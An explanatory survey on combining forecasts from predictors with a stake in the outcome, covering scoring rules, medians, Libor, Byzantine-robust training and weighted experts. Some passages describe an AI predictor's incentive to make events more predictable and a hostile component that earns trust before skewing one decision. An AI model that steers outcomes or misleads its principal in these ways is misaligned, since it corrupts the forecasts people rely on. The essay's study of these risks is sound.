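# Combining predictions when some of the predictors have a stake in the outcome

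## Forecasts, combining rules and what counts as a stake

Combining forecasts means forming one prediction from several. Companies do it when they poll their staff, weather services when they run many simulations, and machine-learning engineers when they take a vote among several models. The reasoning is that predictors have different information and their errors partly cancel. Most of the theory assumes that the predictors cannot affect what they predict and have no stake in the outcome. A smaller body of work, spread across economics, statistics and AI safety, drops one or both of those assumptions.

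Suppose a software company wants to know whether its next product will ship by 30 June. It asks five people for a probability, averages their answers and plans its advertising around the result. Four of them have no influence over the release, but the fifth is an engineer who can hold back a piece of code for a week without anybody noticing. Chakraborty and Das use nearly the same example in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, alongside a congressional staffer who bets on a vote and a referee who bets on a match. They note that such people are sometimes well informed precisely because they can affect the outcome. Dropping the engineer from the panel would remove the conflict of interest, but it might also remove the best forecast.

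Each member of the panel is a component. A component can also be a trader in a market, a hypothesis in a statistical model, or one AI model among several. The aggregation rule turns the components' reports into one forecast or decision. The principal is the person or system that asks for the forecast and uses it, here the company.

The company averages the reports. The median is the middle report, so one extreme report cannot move it far. A weighted mixture is an average that gives some components more weight, usually because they have predicted better so far. In a prediction market, the components trade a contract that pays, say, one dollar if the event happens, and the price serves as the combined forecast. In a mixture of experts, which is a neural network with many subnetworks, a learned part called a router sends each input to only a few of them.

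### Paying for honest forecasts

A principal who wants honest forecasts has to give forecasters an incentive to report what they believe, and the obvious payment rule fails to do this. Suppose the company fines each forecaster by the distance between the report and the result, where "on time" counts as 1 and "late" as 0. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a fine of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 1 lowers the expected fine to 0.30, so the forecaster does better by overstating the chance.

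A proper scoring rule is a payment without this defect. Forecasters who report what they believe expect to be paid at least as much as they would be for any other report. The rule is strictly proper if they would expect less from every other report. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest, and to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that gave the first clear statement of the general condition.

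Two strictly proper rules account for most of what follows. Write r for the reported probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. As penalties, where lower is better, they are:

- quadratic (or Brier) loss: (r − x)²
- logarithmic loss: −log r if the event happens, −log(1 − r) if it does not

The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the quadratic score, and Metaculus, another such site, uses the logarithmic score. Logarithmic loss is also what developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

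Return to the forecaster who believes 0.7. Under quadratic loss an honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A report of 0.9 looks bolder, and it does cost less if the product ships on time, but its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A little algebra shows why honesty wins at every belief. If p is the forecaster's belief, the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

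The term (r − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals p. In the example it is 0.2² = 0.04, the difference between 0.21 and 0.25.

### Why a predictable world pays better

The other term, p(1 − p), is the loss an honest forecaster still expects because the event is uncertain. It does not contain r, so changing the report cannot reduce it, but a change in the world that moves p closer to 0 or 1 can.

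| True chance of the event | Honest expected quadratic loss | Honest expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Suppose the engineer is back on the panel and the company pays each member $1,000 times one minus the quadratic loss. If the release has an even chance of shipping on time, the engineer reports 0.5 and expects $750. If the engineer quietly holds back code until the chance is 0.1, and then reports 0.1, the expected payment rises to $910. Speeding up the release until the chance is 0.9, and reporting 0.9, would also raise it to $910, but withholding code is usually less work than finishing it early. The engineer reports honestly and the company gets an accurate forecast, but the payment rule gives the engineer an expected $160 more for making a delay likely.

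The scoring rule still meets its definition, but that definition assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event, and this assumption has failed. McCarthy's 1956 paper listed it among its premises, in a passage quoted by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption without stating it.

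Choosing a different proper rule does not remove this effect. This follows from a general characterisation that Gneiting and Raftery (2004) proved in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. For any fixed report, the expected loss is a straight line in the true chance p, because it is p times the loss if the event happens plus (1 − p) times the loss if it doesn't. Under a proper rule, an honest report has the lowest expected loss at every p, so an honest forecaster's expected loss follows the lower edge of these lines. That edge is dome-shaped, and under a strictly proper rule it has no straight stretch, so it cannot be level. No strictly proper rule can therefore leave a forecaster, judged alone, indifferent to how likely the event is. If the rule treats "yes" and "no" alike, as both rules above do, the dome peaks at 0.5 and the forecaster gains from any push towards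 certainty, in either direction.

The company can remove the incentive to cause a delay by adding a bonus that depends only on the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such a bonus leaves the incentive for honesty unchanged. If the company also promises each panel member $1,000 when the product ships on time, the engineer expects $1,250 at even odds and only $1,010 after causing a delay. Any increase in the chance of shipping on time now raises the engineer's expected payment. But to guarantee this at every starting probability, the bonus must be as large as the whole accuracy payment, and the company must offer it to everyone on the panel who could cause a delay. The method also requires the company to know which outcome it wants, and many forecasting questions have no agreed good outcome.

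*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) argues that an AI system that chooses its predictions to maximize their expected score, and whose predictions can affect events, has an incentive to make the world more predictable, regardless of the effect on inflation, crime or health care. The arithmetic shows only that this incentive exists. Whether training produces systems that choose predictions this way is a harder question.

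### Two sources of a stake

A stake is any reason for a component to prefer one outcome, or one combined forecast, to another. When the component is a hypothesis in a mixture or a trained network rather than a person, "prefer" means that its reports vary in a way that favours some result, as they would if it wanted that result. The mathematics does not depend on whether it actually wants anything.

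Some stakes come from outside the forecasting arrangement. The engineer may have a bonus that depends on the ship date, or a manager on the panel may fear that a gloomy forecast will end the project. Chakraborty and Das mention the political supporter who puts a large sum into an election market to make a candidate look stronger. Such interests are common inside firms, but they need not ruin a forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2010), in *Corporate prediction markets*, examined markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous basic-materials company and found them relatively efficient, even though traders might well have had ulterior motives. These were employees of three firms trading under ordinary incentives, so we can infer little from the result about a predictor with a large stake and the freedom to act on it.

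Other stakes exist only because predictions are rewarded for accuracy. One is a preference for predictable outcomes. A market position creates a more specific stake, since a trader who holds contracts on "late" profits from a delay. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that an in-house market on a product's release may reward sabotage by people who, before the market opened, had no reason to harm the product.

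The way a principal uses the scores can also create an interest, even when the scoring rule is strictly proper. Many tournaments give their prize to whoever has the best total score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) considers two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If there is only one event and both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster believes has a 0.2 chance. By reporting 0.95 instead, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, which they believe has a 0.8 chance. According to the paper, the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, chose its top forecasters by this kind of ranking.

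Something similar happens when a member's pay depends on the panel's combined forecast, even if the member doesn't care when the product ships. The formula above then applies with r as the combined forecast, so the member wants that number to be close to his or her own belief. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) uses this interest as the starting point for a method of reaching consensus. Under plain averaging, it leads to exaggeration. If four members average 0.5 and the fifth believes 0.7, an honest report brings the combined forecast to 0.54, while a report of 1 brings it to 0.6, closer to the fifth member's belief.

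Sometimes the score itself is flawed. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) examined a quadratic score weighted by participation, which resembles a proper rule but is not one. In one of its scenarios, a forecaster who exaggerated a forecast from 60% to 75% improved the score by 12%. Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the forecasting study, told the investigators that it had raised the flaw during a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and that the other participants had voted to leave it in place.

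### What an interested component can do

A stake does no harm by itself; it also matters what the predictor has the power to do. A meteorologist paid for accuracy benefits from settled weather but cannot bring it about. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, distinguish price manipulation, in which a trader moves the price because a decision depends on it, from outcome manipulation, in which a trader changes the event. Each label combines a motive with a method, but it helps to consider the two separately, because an engineer with a bonus at risk can delay the product as easily as misreport its chances, and so can an engineer whose only interest is the forecasting prize.

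The simplest thing a predictor with a stake can do is report falsely, as when the manager believes 0.3 and says 0.9. In a market, the false report can take the form of a trade. Conitzer's *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* describes a trader who sells when her private information favours buying. Other traders read the sale as bad news and push the price down further, and she then buys cheaply.

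If the aggregation rule gives more weight to members with good records, a member with a stake in one question can also build up weight by forecasting faithfully on other questions for years, then use it to skew the combined forecast on that one.

A component's third power is that its forecast can change the event. If the company announces a 95% chance of shipping on time, the testers may relax and the date may slip. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that prompts social distancing and so prevents the infections. A component that foresees the reaction can choose its forecast to cause that reaction. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) studied an expert in this position under two classes of model and found that strictly proper rules no longer reward reporting the true probability. A fixed point, meaning a forecast that remains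 correct after people have reacted to it, may still exist, but a different forecast can score best.

A component can also use its forecast to influence a decision. Suppose the company asks for two forecasts, one for hiring contractors and one for carrying on without them, and chooses whichever option looks better. A component with a stake in avoiding contractors can give a falsely poor forecast for hiring them. If the company then doesn't hire them, nobody learns what would have happened, so no score can penalise the false forecast.

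Finally, a component may act on the event directly, as the engineer does, without needing a false report or a public reaction. The temptation depends on what else the component stands to gain or lose. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, modelled two employees who trade on whether their own project will meet its deadline. When the cost or reward of effort itself falls within a suitable range, the employees work exactly as hard as they would without the market and report truthfully.

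A defence against one of these powers need not work against another, and it can make matters worse. Taking the median limits the effect of a false report from the engineer but does nothing about the withheld code. A strictly proper payment removes the reason for the false report but, in the example, pays an extra $160 for the delay. Weighting members by past accuracy would give the engineer even more influence, since someone who decides the date and then forecasts it will soon have the best record on the panel. Hudson observes that asking for a separate forecast for each possible response removes the forecast's effect on the event when that effect comes through the response. However, it also lets the forecaster influence which response the principal picks.

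## Means, medians and other ways to limit one false report

Suppose a panel member cannot delay the product or influence the company's decisions, and can only submit one false number. How far that number moves the combined forecast depends on the aggregation rule.

Five members put the chance of shipping by 30 June at 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.20. The mean and median are both 0.15. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, is also 0.15. The logarithmic pool converts each probability p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), averages those and converts the average back to a probability, which gives 0.146. The last two columns give the results when one member reports 1 instead.

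| Rule | Original reports | The 0.20 becomes 1 | The 0.10 becomes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.177 |
| Median | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.146 | 1 | 1 |

The mean moves by a fifth of the change in the report. The median doesn't move in the first case, because the false report was already above the middle. In the second case a low report rises above the others, so the median becomes 0.18. The other four reports are 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.20, so the fifth member can't move the median outside the range from 0.15 to 0.18. That range is narrow only because the other members nearly agree. If they had reported 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the fifth member could have set the median anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.

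The logarithmic pool does not limit the effect of one false report. A report of 1 has infinite log odds, so the average is infinite and the pool is 1, whatever the others report. Similarly, a report of 0 makes the pool 0. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect. If one member reports 0 and another reports 1, the formula becomes 0/0 and gives no answer. The company could forbid reports of exactly 0 or 1, but a report of 0.99 from the fifth member would still raise the pool from 0.146 to 0.36, and 0.9999 would raise it to 0.59.

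People use the logarithmic pool anyway because it often forecasts well. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), it typically beats the mean on real data, perhaps because it gives weight to experts who consider something very unlikely. It combines reports of 0.001 and 0.5 into about 0.03, while their mean is about 0.25. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out which rule is correct for which kind of disagreement. Averaging is correct when each report describes a different scenario and only one of the scenarios applies. If two members start from even odds and have independent evidence, multiplying their odds is correct. Two reports of 0.8 then justify a forecast of 0.94, although their mean and median are both 0.8.

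### Moulin's theorem

A member who wants the combined forecast to be close to his or her own belief has an incentive to exaggerate under plain averaging, but not under the median. If the median is 0.15, the member who believes 0.18 cannot raise it, because any report above 0.15 leaves it unchanged and any report below 0.15 can only lower it. Reporting 0.18 therefore does as well as any other report. The trimmed mean can still reward exaggeration. If the same member reports 1 instead of 0.18, the trimmed mean rises from 0.15 to 0.157, which is closer to the member's belief.

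A rule is strategyproof if no member can get a result it likes better by misreporting its preference. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the strategyproof rules for single-peaked preferences, a common kind in which each member has a favourite result and likes results less as they move away from it in either direction. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, gives a precise statement. A rule that uses only the members' reported favourites and treats all n members alike is strategyproof exactly when its result is the median of the n reports and n + 1 fixed numbers. Later writers call the fixed numbers phantom voters. For an odd number of members, putting half of the phantoms at 0 and half at 1 gives the ordinary median.

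The theorem follows from looking at the results that one member can still reach when everyone else's reports are fixed. A strategyproof rule has to give the member the best of these results, whatever the member's favourite is. The reachable results must form an interval. If they had a gap, two people could share a favourite inside it but prefer opposite ends, and a rule that uses only the favourite could not give both of them their best result. The rule therefore returns the member's report if it lies inside the interval and the nearer end if it lies outside, which is the median of the report and the two ends.

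Applying this argument to each member leaves one free number for every subset of the panel. Treating members alike reduces these to n + 1, one for each possible subset size. The number for size k is the result when k members report 1 and everyone else reports 0.

The principal can choose these numbers. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) discusses the rule that spaces them evenly from 0 to 1. This is the only strategyproof rule that is also proportional, so if two of five members report 1 and the rest report 0, the result is 0.4. The rule gives 0.20 for the original five reports, higher than the mean or the median, and it still gives 0.20 if any one of the five switches to 1.

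The theorem still holds when people collude. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that when preferences are single-peaked on a line, any rule that resists misreporting by individuals also resists misreporting by groups.

However, the theorem is about what members want the combined forecast to be, and it offers no way to find out what they believe. The manager who fears for the project has a favourite result of 1, so reporting 1 is honest in Moulin's sense, even if the manager believes the probability is 0.3. The median limits the report's effect, but the company does not learn what the manager believes. The theorem may also not apply to a member with no outside stake, since someone who would change their mind after seeing the other reports has no fixed favourite result.

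### A trimmed mean with money at stake

Libor and Euribor, two benchmark interest rates, show how much influence a trimmed mean leaves to members with a stake in the result. Each day, banks on a panel reported a borrowing rate. The calculating agent discarded the top and bottom quarter of the reports for Libor, or the top and bottom 15% for Euribor, and averaged the rest. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on these rates, and the banks held some of them. In 2012 a US regulator fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reporting.

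One bank can move a trimmed mean even if its own report is discarded as extreme. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) call the opposite belief a common misconception in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, where they use daily reports from 2005 to mid-2012 to calculate how much influence a bank could have had. On 29 June 2012, for example, seven banks reported for the Australian dollar rate. If the bank with the lowest report had matched the highest instead, its report would still have been discarded, but a report of 3.99% would have dropped out of the average and one of 4.03% would have replaced it. This would have raised the result by 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

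| Benchmark | Banks on the panel, June 2012 | Average effect of one bank | Average effect of three banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar Libor | 7 | 1.13 basis points | 3.47 basis points |
| US dollar Libor | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it stood to gain or lose €68 million for each basis point, so even effects this small could be worth a lot of money. Using the median would have reduced the effects by about a third. Picking one bank's report at random would not have reduced the average effect.

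The figures measure the banks' potential influence, not actual manipulation. Honest reports varied so much from day to day that no one could detect manipulation from the reports alone. This variation also increased the influence each bank could have. For US dollar Libor, the average effect that three banks could have had rose from 0.16 basis points before July 2007 to 2.15 afterwards, when the financial crisis widened the differences between reports.

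### Forecasts with several outcomes

Suppose the company wants probabilities for three outcomes: on time, late and cancelled. It could take the median for each outcome separately. This coordinate-wise median is still strategyproof, but the three medians may not add up to 1. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three members who are each certain of a different outcome. Each outcome then has two reports of 0 and one of 1, so all three medians are 0. When the medians are not all 0, the company could rescale them to add up to 1. But a report about one outcome would then affect the probabilities of the others, and strategyproofness would no longer be guaranteed.

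The geometric median avoids this problem. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, and in the example it gives one third to each outcome. No minority can move it anywhere they choose, whereas a single member can do that to an ordinary average of unrestricted vectors. The geometric median behaves as if each member pulled the result towards his or her report with the same force, however far away the report is. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes that moving a report further out in the same direction changes nothing. A member can still gain by changing the direction of the pull. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a simple case in which an honest report leaves the result 1.15 times as far from the member's target as the best false report would.

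El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that this ratio has no upper limit. A member can gain a lot by misreporting when the other reports lie close to a single line, as they might when a panel disagrees mainly about one question. The best false report then lies nearer that line than the member's true target does. If everyone misreports this way, the reports move even closer to the line, and the incentive to misreport grows. The possible gain is limited when there are many members and their reports come from a smooth distribution, and the limit depends on how unevenly the reports spread in different directions. The largest gains also require the member's target to be in a very particular place, so the researchers expect strong incentives to misreport to be rare in practice.

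### Robust averaging in distributed training

Engineers face a similar problem when they train one AI model on many machines. Each machine sends a server proposed changes to the model's parameters, which may number in the millions, and the server usually averages them. A faulty or hostile machine, which engineers call Byzantine, can send anything. Engineers usually assume that at most f of the n machines are Byzantine, with f less than half of n. Without this limit, no rule can work in general, because the bad machines could match or outnumber the good ones.

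The server can take the median or trimmed mean of each parameter separately. Another rule, Krum, compares whole lists. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) defines a list's Krum score as the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server adopts the list with the lowest score. The standard guarantee requires n to be at least 2f + 3. A variant, MultiKrum, averages several low-scoring lists.

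These rules limit the damage but leave some error. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) measures this error as the squared distance between the rule's result and the average of the honest inputs, divided by the variance of the honest inputs. If up to f of the n inputs may be dishonest, no rule can keep this ratio below f/(n − 2f) in every case.

Suppose four of five members report 0.10, the fifth reports 0.90, and the principal knows that at most one of them is lying. If the four are honest, they agree exactly, so a robust rule must return 0.10. But if the member who said 0.90 is honest and one of the others is lying, the average of the honest forecasts is 0.30 and the rule is off by 0.20. The squared error is then 0.04 and the variance of the honest forecasts is 0.12, so the ratio is one third, which equals f/(n − 2f) for f = 1 and n = 5.

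Popular rules can do much worse than this minimum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, though practitioners already preferred it to Krum. With 20 machines, one of them bad, the minimum is 0.056. By their formulas, Krum's worst-case ratio is between 0.9 and 6.2, and MultiKrum's is between 0.22 and 1.9 when it averages 19 lists. Krum does badly because it adopts one list and ignores the information in the others.

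When the honest machines hold different data, their lists differ, and the server can misclassify an honest outlier as an attacker. To reduce this problem, Allouah and colleagues replace each list with the average of the n − f lists nearest to it, including itself, before applying a robust rule. This gives a final error of the best possible order of magnitude, but the error cannot reach zero while the honest machines' lists differ.

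An attacker may also avoid looking like an outlier. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes attacks that change each parameter slightly but add up to a large change overall. For example, shifting each of a million parameters by 0.01 moves the whole list a distance of 10. Machines that come and go cause another problem. According to *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026), the guarantees depend on the share of bad machines among those taking part in each round, so a system with few bad machines overall can still have an unsafe round.

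### Adversarial experts and the lone informed member

A principal who wants a forecast cares about the average of the honest reports only as a guide to the truth. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) studies how to estimate the truth when some experts are adversaries. In the main model, each expert answers yes or no. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in ways the principal does not know. The adversaries know the truth, see the honest answers and coordinate their own. Guo and Kong compare each rule for combining the answers with an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest answers and knows how they are related, and look for the rule with the smallest worst-case gap.

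If the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, the best rule is a trimmed mean that discards as many reports at each end as there are adversaries. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand and honest experts are right 80% of the time. The paper's formula then gives a worst-case gap of 0.225 when 10% of the panel is adversarial and 0.35 when 30% is. At 37.5% the gap reaches 0.5, which the principal could achieve by ignoring the panel and always answering one half, so the panel can be worthless even when adversaries are well short of a majority. Adding members does not help if the share of adversaries stays the same.

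Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, adding adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. Majority vote and a randomised form of the trimmed mean both reached about 96% accuracy, close to the 98% of a single model trained on all the data. Plain averaging got much worse as the number of adversaries grew. When a few adversaries answered at random instead, averaging beat Guo and Kong's rule for squared loss, because that rule was too cautious.

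Classifiers trained on similar data are about equally well informed, so ignoring outliers discards little information. The result is very different when one member knows far more than the rest. In an appendix, Guo and Kong consider a panel whose members report probabilities. One honest member knows the answer, and the other honest members know only that the odds are even. A single adversary can then report the opposite of the informed member. The principal sees one 0, one 1 and otherwise only 0.5s, whichever answer is true, and can do no better than forecast 0.5. The expected quadratic loss is 0.25 however many uninformed members there are, while the ideal forecaster's loss is zero.

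Honest panels also have a worst case, though for small panels its proven minimum is much lower. For two honest experts with independent evidence, *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) cites an earlier proof that no rule can guarantee a gap below 0.0225, and raises that figure to 0.0234 when the principal knows less about the possible outcomes. Asking experts for more than a probability may help. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) shows that one additional question can be enough to combine all the experts' information optimally, and that self-interested experts will answer truthfully if the others do. Truthful answers are harder to get from an adversary whose outside stake exceeds any reward for them.

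Discarding outliers also doesn't correct an error that most members share. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) finds that models can be individually calibrated, so that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and still produce a biased combined forecast. This can happen without deliberate misreporting, when developers tune each model to its own objective on overlapping data.

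The choice between the mean and the median therefore depends on how often a lone extreme report is right. Suppose four panel members put the probability that the product ships on time at 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18, and the engineer puts it at 1. The engineer may have just seen the finished code, or may be protecting a bonus. The median is 0.15, the mean is 0.31 and the logarithmic pool is 1. Under quadratic loss, the median does best of the three if the product ships on time after fewer than 23% of such reports, the mean does best between 23% and about 65%, and the logarithmic pool does best above that. The company needs a record of the engineer's earlier forecasts and their outcomes to tell which range applies.

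## Weights earned by past accuracy

A principal can use such a record by giving each component a weight and adjusting it after every outcome. A Bayesian mixture averages the components' probabilities according to their weights. When the outcome is known, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the component gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

new weight = old weight × component's probability of the outcome ÷ mixture's probability of the outcome

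Suppose the engineer and a tester start with weights of 0.5. The engineer gives a milestone a 0.8 chance and the tester gives it 0.4, so their weighted average is 0.6. If the team reaches the milestone, the engineer's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67 and the tester's falls to 0.33.

Over any number of rounds, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of a component with initial weight w by at most log(1/w). The proof starts by multiplying together the probabilities that the mixture gave to each outcome in turn. This product is the average of the components' own products, weighted by their initial weights, so it is at least w times the product for the component with weight w. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the bound. Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), the excess is at most 1 bit for an initial weight of one half and about 10 bits for a weight of one thousandth.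 The proof assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise, so the bound also holds for the universal prior, a mixture of all computer programs.

Multiplicative weights algorithms extend the idea to other losses. Hedge, one of these algorithms, multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss), where the learning rate η controls how quickly the weights change. With logarithmic loss and η = 1, Hedge is the Bayesian mixture. The closely related multiplicative weights update multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss instead. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard guarantee for losses between 0 and 1. With K components and T rounds, regret grows no faster than √(T ln K), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

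### One hundred rounds of agreement

Suppose an honest component and a hostile one each start with a weight of 0.5 and give identical forecasts for 100 rounds. Every update multiplies both weights by the same number, so both stay at 0.5. In round 101 the honest component gives an event a probability of 0.01 and the hostile one gives it 0.99, so the mixture's probability is 0.5.

| | The event fails | The event happens |
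|---|---|---|
| Mixture's loss in round 101 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Honest component's loss | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Hostile component's loss | 6.64 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Hostile weight afterwards | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If the event does not happen, the mixture has lost 0.99 bits more than the honest component, which is within the limit of 1 bit. But suppose the event is a serious product fault, and the company cancels a launch whenever the forecast of a fault reaches 0.3. The company has then cancelled a launch that should have gone ahead because of the false report. The bound gives this round the same weight as any other, although the decision may matter more than the previous 100 together, and the hostile component can wait for such a round. Postponing the decision when the forecasters disagreed this strongly would have avoided the error.

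The hostile component can start with a small weight. Suppose 100 components begin with equal weights and 98 of them always predict 0.5. The other two, one honest and one hostile, both predict 0.9, and 18 of the first 20 events happen. Those two then hold 97% of the weight, split equally between them. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) traces the general idea to the economics of repeated games, where a player can profit by building a reputation for being a type of player it is not.

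If the hostile component can bring the event about, it gains both influence over the decision and a higher weight, 0.99. If the two components disagree in the same way in round 102, the mixture's forecast is 0.98. From then on, the mixture can lose up to 6.64 bits more than the honest component. The original bound still holds, because the honest component also lost 6.64 bits in round 101. Regret compares forecasts on the outcomes that occurred, even if a component caused them.

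Two papers from 2020 study hostile experts under multiplicative weights. In *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System*, one expert is honest with a fixed accuracy, while the other knows every outcome in advance and chooses when to be wrong. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* derives upper and lower bounds on the damage and concludes that the standard algorithm cannot resist such an expert, though an adaptive version does as well as possible in the long run. In both papers, the hostile expert tries to maximise total loss, so neither result limits the harm from one well-chosen round.

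### Components that want weight

A predictor with no stake in the outcome may still want weight, because weight brings influence and reputation. FiveThirtyEight, for example, combined polls and published ratings of pollsters' accuracy, and a pollster with a low rating could lose business. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, assume that each expert reports whatever maximises its expected weight after the next update. The update multiplies the expert's current weight, which is fixed, by a factor that depends on the report, so the expert maximises the expected value of that factor. Honesty is therefore always optimal if and only if the factor is a proper scoring rule. This remains true if experts collude to maximise their combined weight.

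An update factor of 1 − η × (quadratic loss) passes this test. An update based on absolute loss, the distance between report and outcome, fails just as a fine based on that distance does, because an expert who believes 0.49 does best by reporting 0. If a second expert believes and reports 1, the algorithm receives reports that average 0.5, although the experts' beliefs average about 0.75.

The Bayesian mixture also fails the test. It multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the outcome, which equals one minus the absolute loss. Suppose a predictor with 1% of the weight believes 0.7 while all the others say 0.5. Its expected weight is 1.16% if it reports honestly and 1.39% if it reports 1, although reporting 1 also carries a 30% risk of losing all its weight permanently. A predictor with the same belief and half the weight has much less reason to exaggerate,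 and maximizes its expected weight by reporting 0.709.

Exaggeration can make the combined forecast much worse. When an algorithm must answer yes or no without using chance, the standard method's long-run absolute loss is at most about twice the best expert's if experts are honest. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that it can be four times the best expert's if they are selfish. Updating the weights with the spherical rule, a proper score, restores honesty and limits the ratio to 3.41. Randomising the answers lowers the limit to 2.62, but under mild conditions no algorithm can bring average regret to zero in the long run. Proper scores also have the drawback of favouring caution. An expert who always says 0.5 gains more weight than one who alternates between completely right and completely wrong, although their absolute losses are equal.

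Freeman and colleagues argue that experts care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight would change nobody's influence. If so, the standard update can reward misreporting even with quadratic loss. Suppose three experts have equal weights and the learning rate is one half. The first expert thinks the event has a 0.5 probability, and the others report 0. The first expert maximizes its expected share by reporting about 0.53, because the others lose weight if the event happens, and a lower loss then raises its share more. Misreporting increases its expected share only slightly, from 38.55% to 38.57%.

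Their solution compares each expert with the weighted average:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss))

An expert's expected new share falls linearly as its expected loss rises, so under a proper loss the expert maximizes that share by reporting honestly. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* makes the same point about update rules that are linear in the loss. The proof of low regret resembles the one for the mixture. The best expert's share starts at 1/K and cannot exceed 1, so the product of its update factors is at most K. This limits how far the expert can beat the average over time. With the best choice of η, regret is at most 2√(T ln K).

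The researchers tested the rule on forecasts of 267 American football games. It did almost exactly as well as the standard multiplicative weights update, although Hedge did better than both. They gave every rule the same reports, so the test doesn't measure how much strategic misreporting would have worsened the standard rules' performance.

The new rule also reduces a component's share only slightly after a single false report. With η set for 101 rounds, the hostile component's failure in round 101 would reduce its share from 50% to 48%, whereas the Bayesian mixture would reduce it to 1%. Under the new rule, it would take about 27 such failures to bring the share below 10%.

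Experts may also plan further ahead than the next update. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) prove in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that Hedge with quadratic scores keeps such experts nearly honest, because a small learning rate η makes an expert's chance of selection depend almost linearly on its own score. For any η below one quarter, a report more than 4η away from an expert's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the other experts do. With η = 0.01, an expert therefore has no reason to report a number more than 0.04 from its belief. The algorithm's regret, measured against the experts' true beliefs, still grows only with √(T ln K). The result assumes that experts consider the events independent and don't change their beliefs in response to one another.

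Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, achieve exact honesty. Before each forecast, their algorithm redraws all penalty points. For each past round, it picks one expert at random and gives that expert a point with a probability that rises with the expert's loss in that round. The expert with the fewest points makes the forecast. With K experts and T rounds, regret grows roughly with √(TK), so exact honesty adds a lot of regret when there are many experts. They suspect that this added regret is unavoidable but have not proved it.

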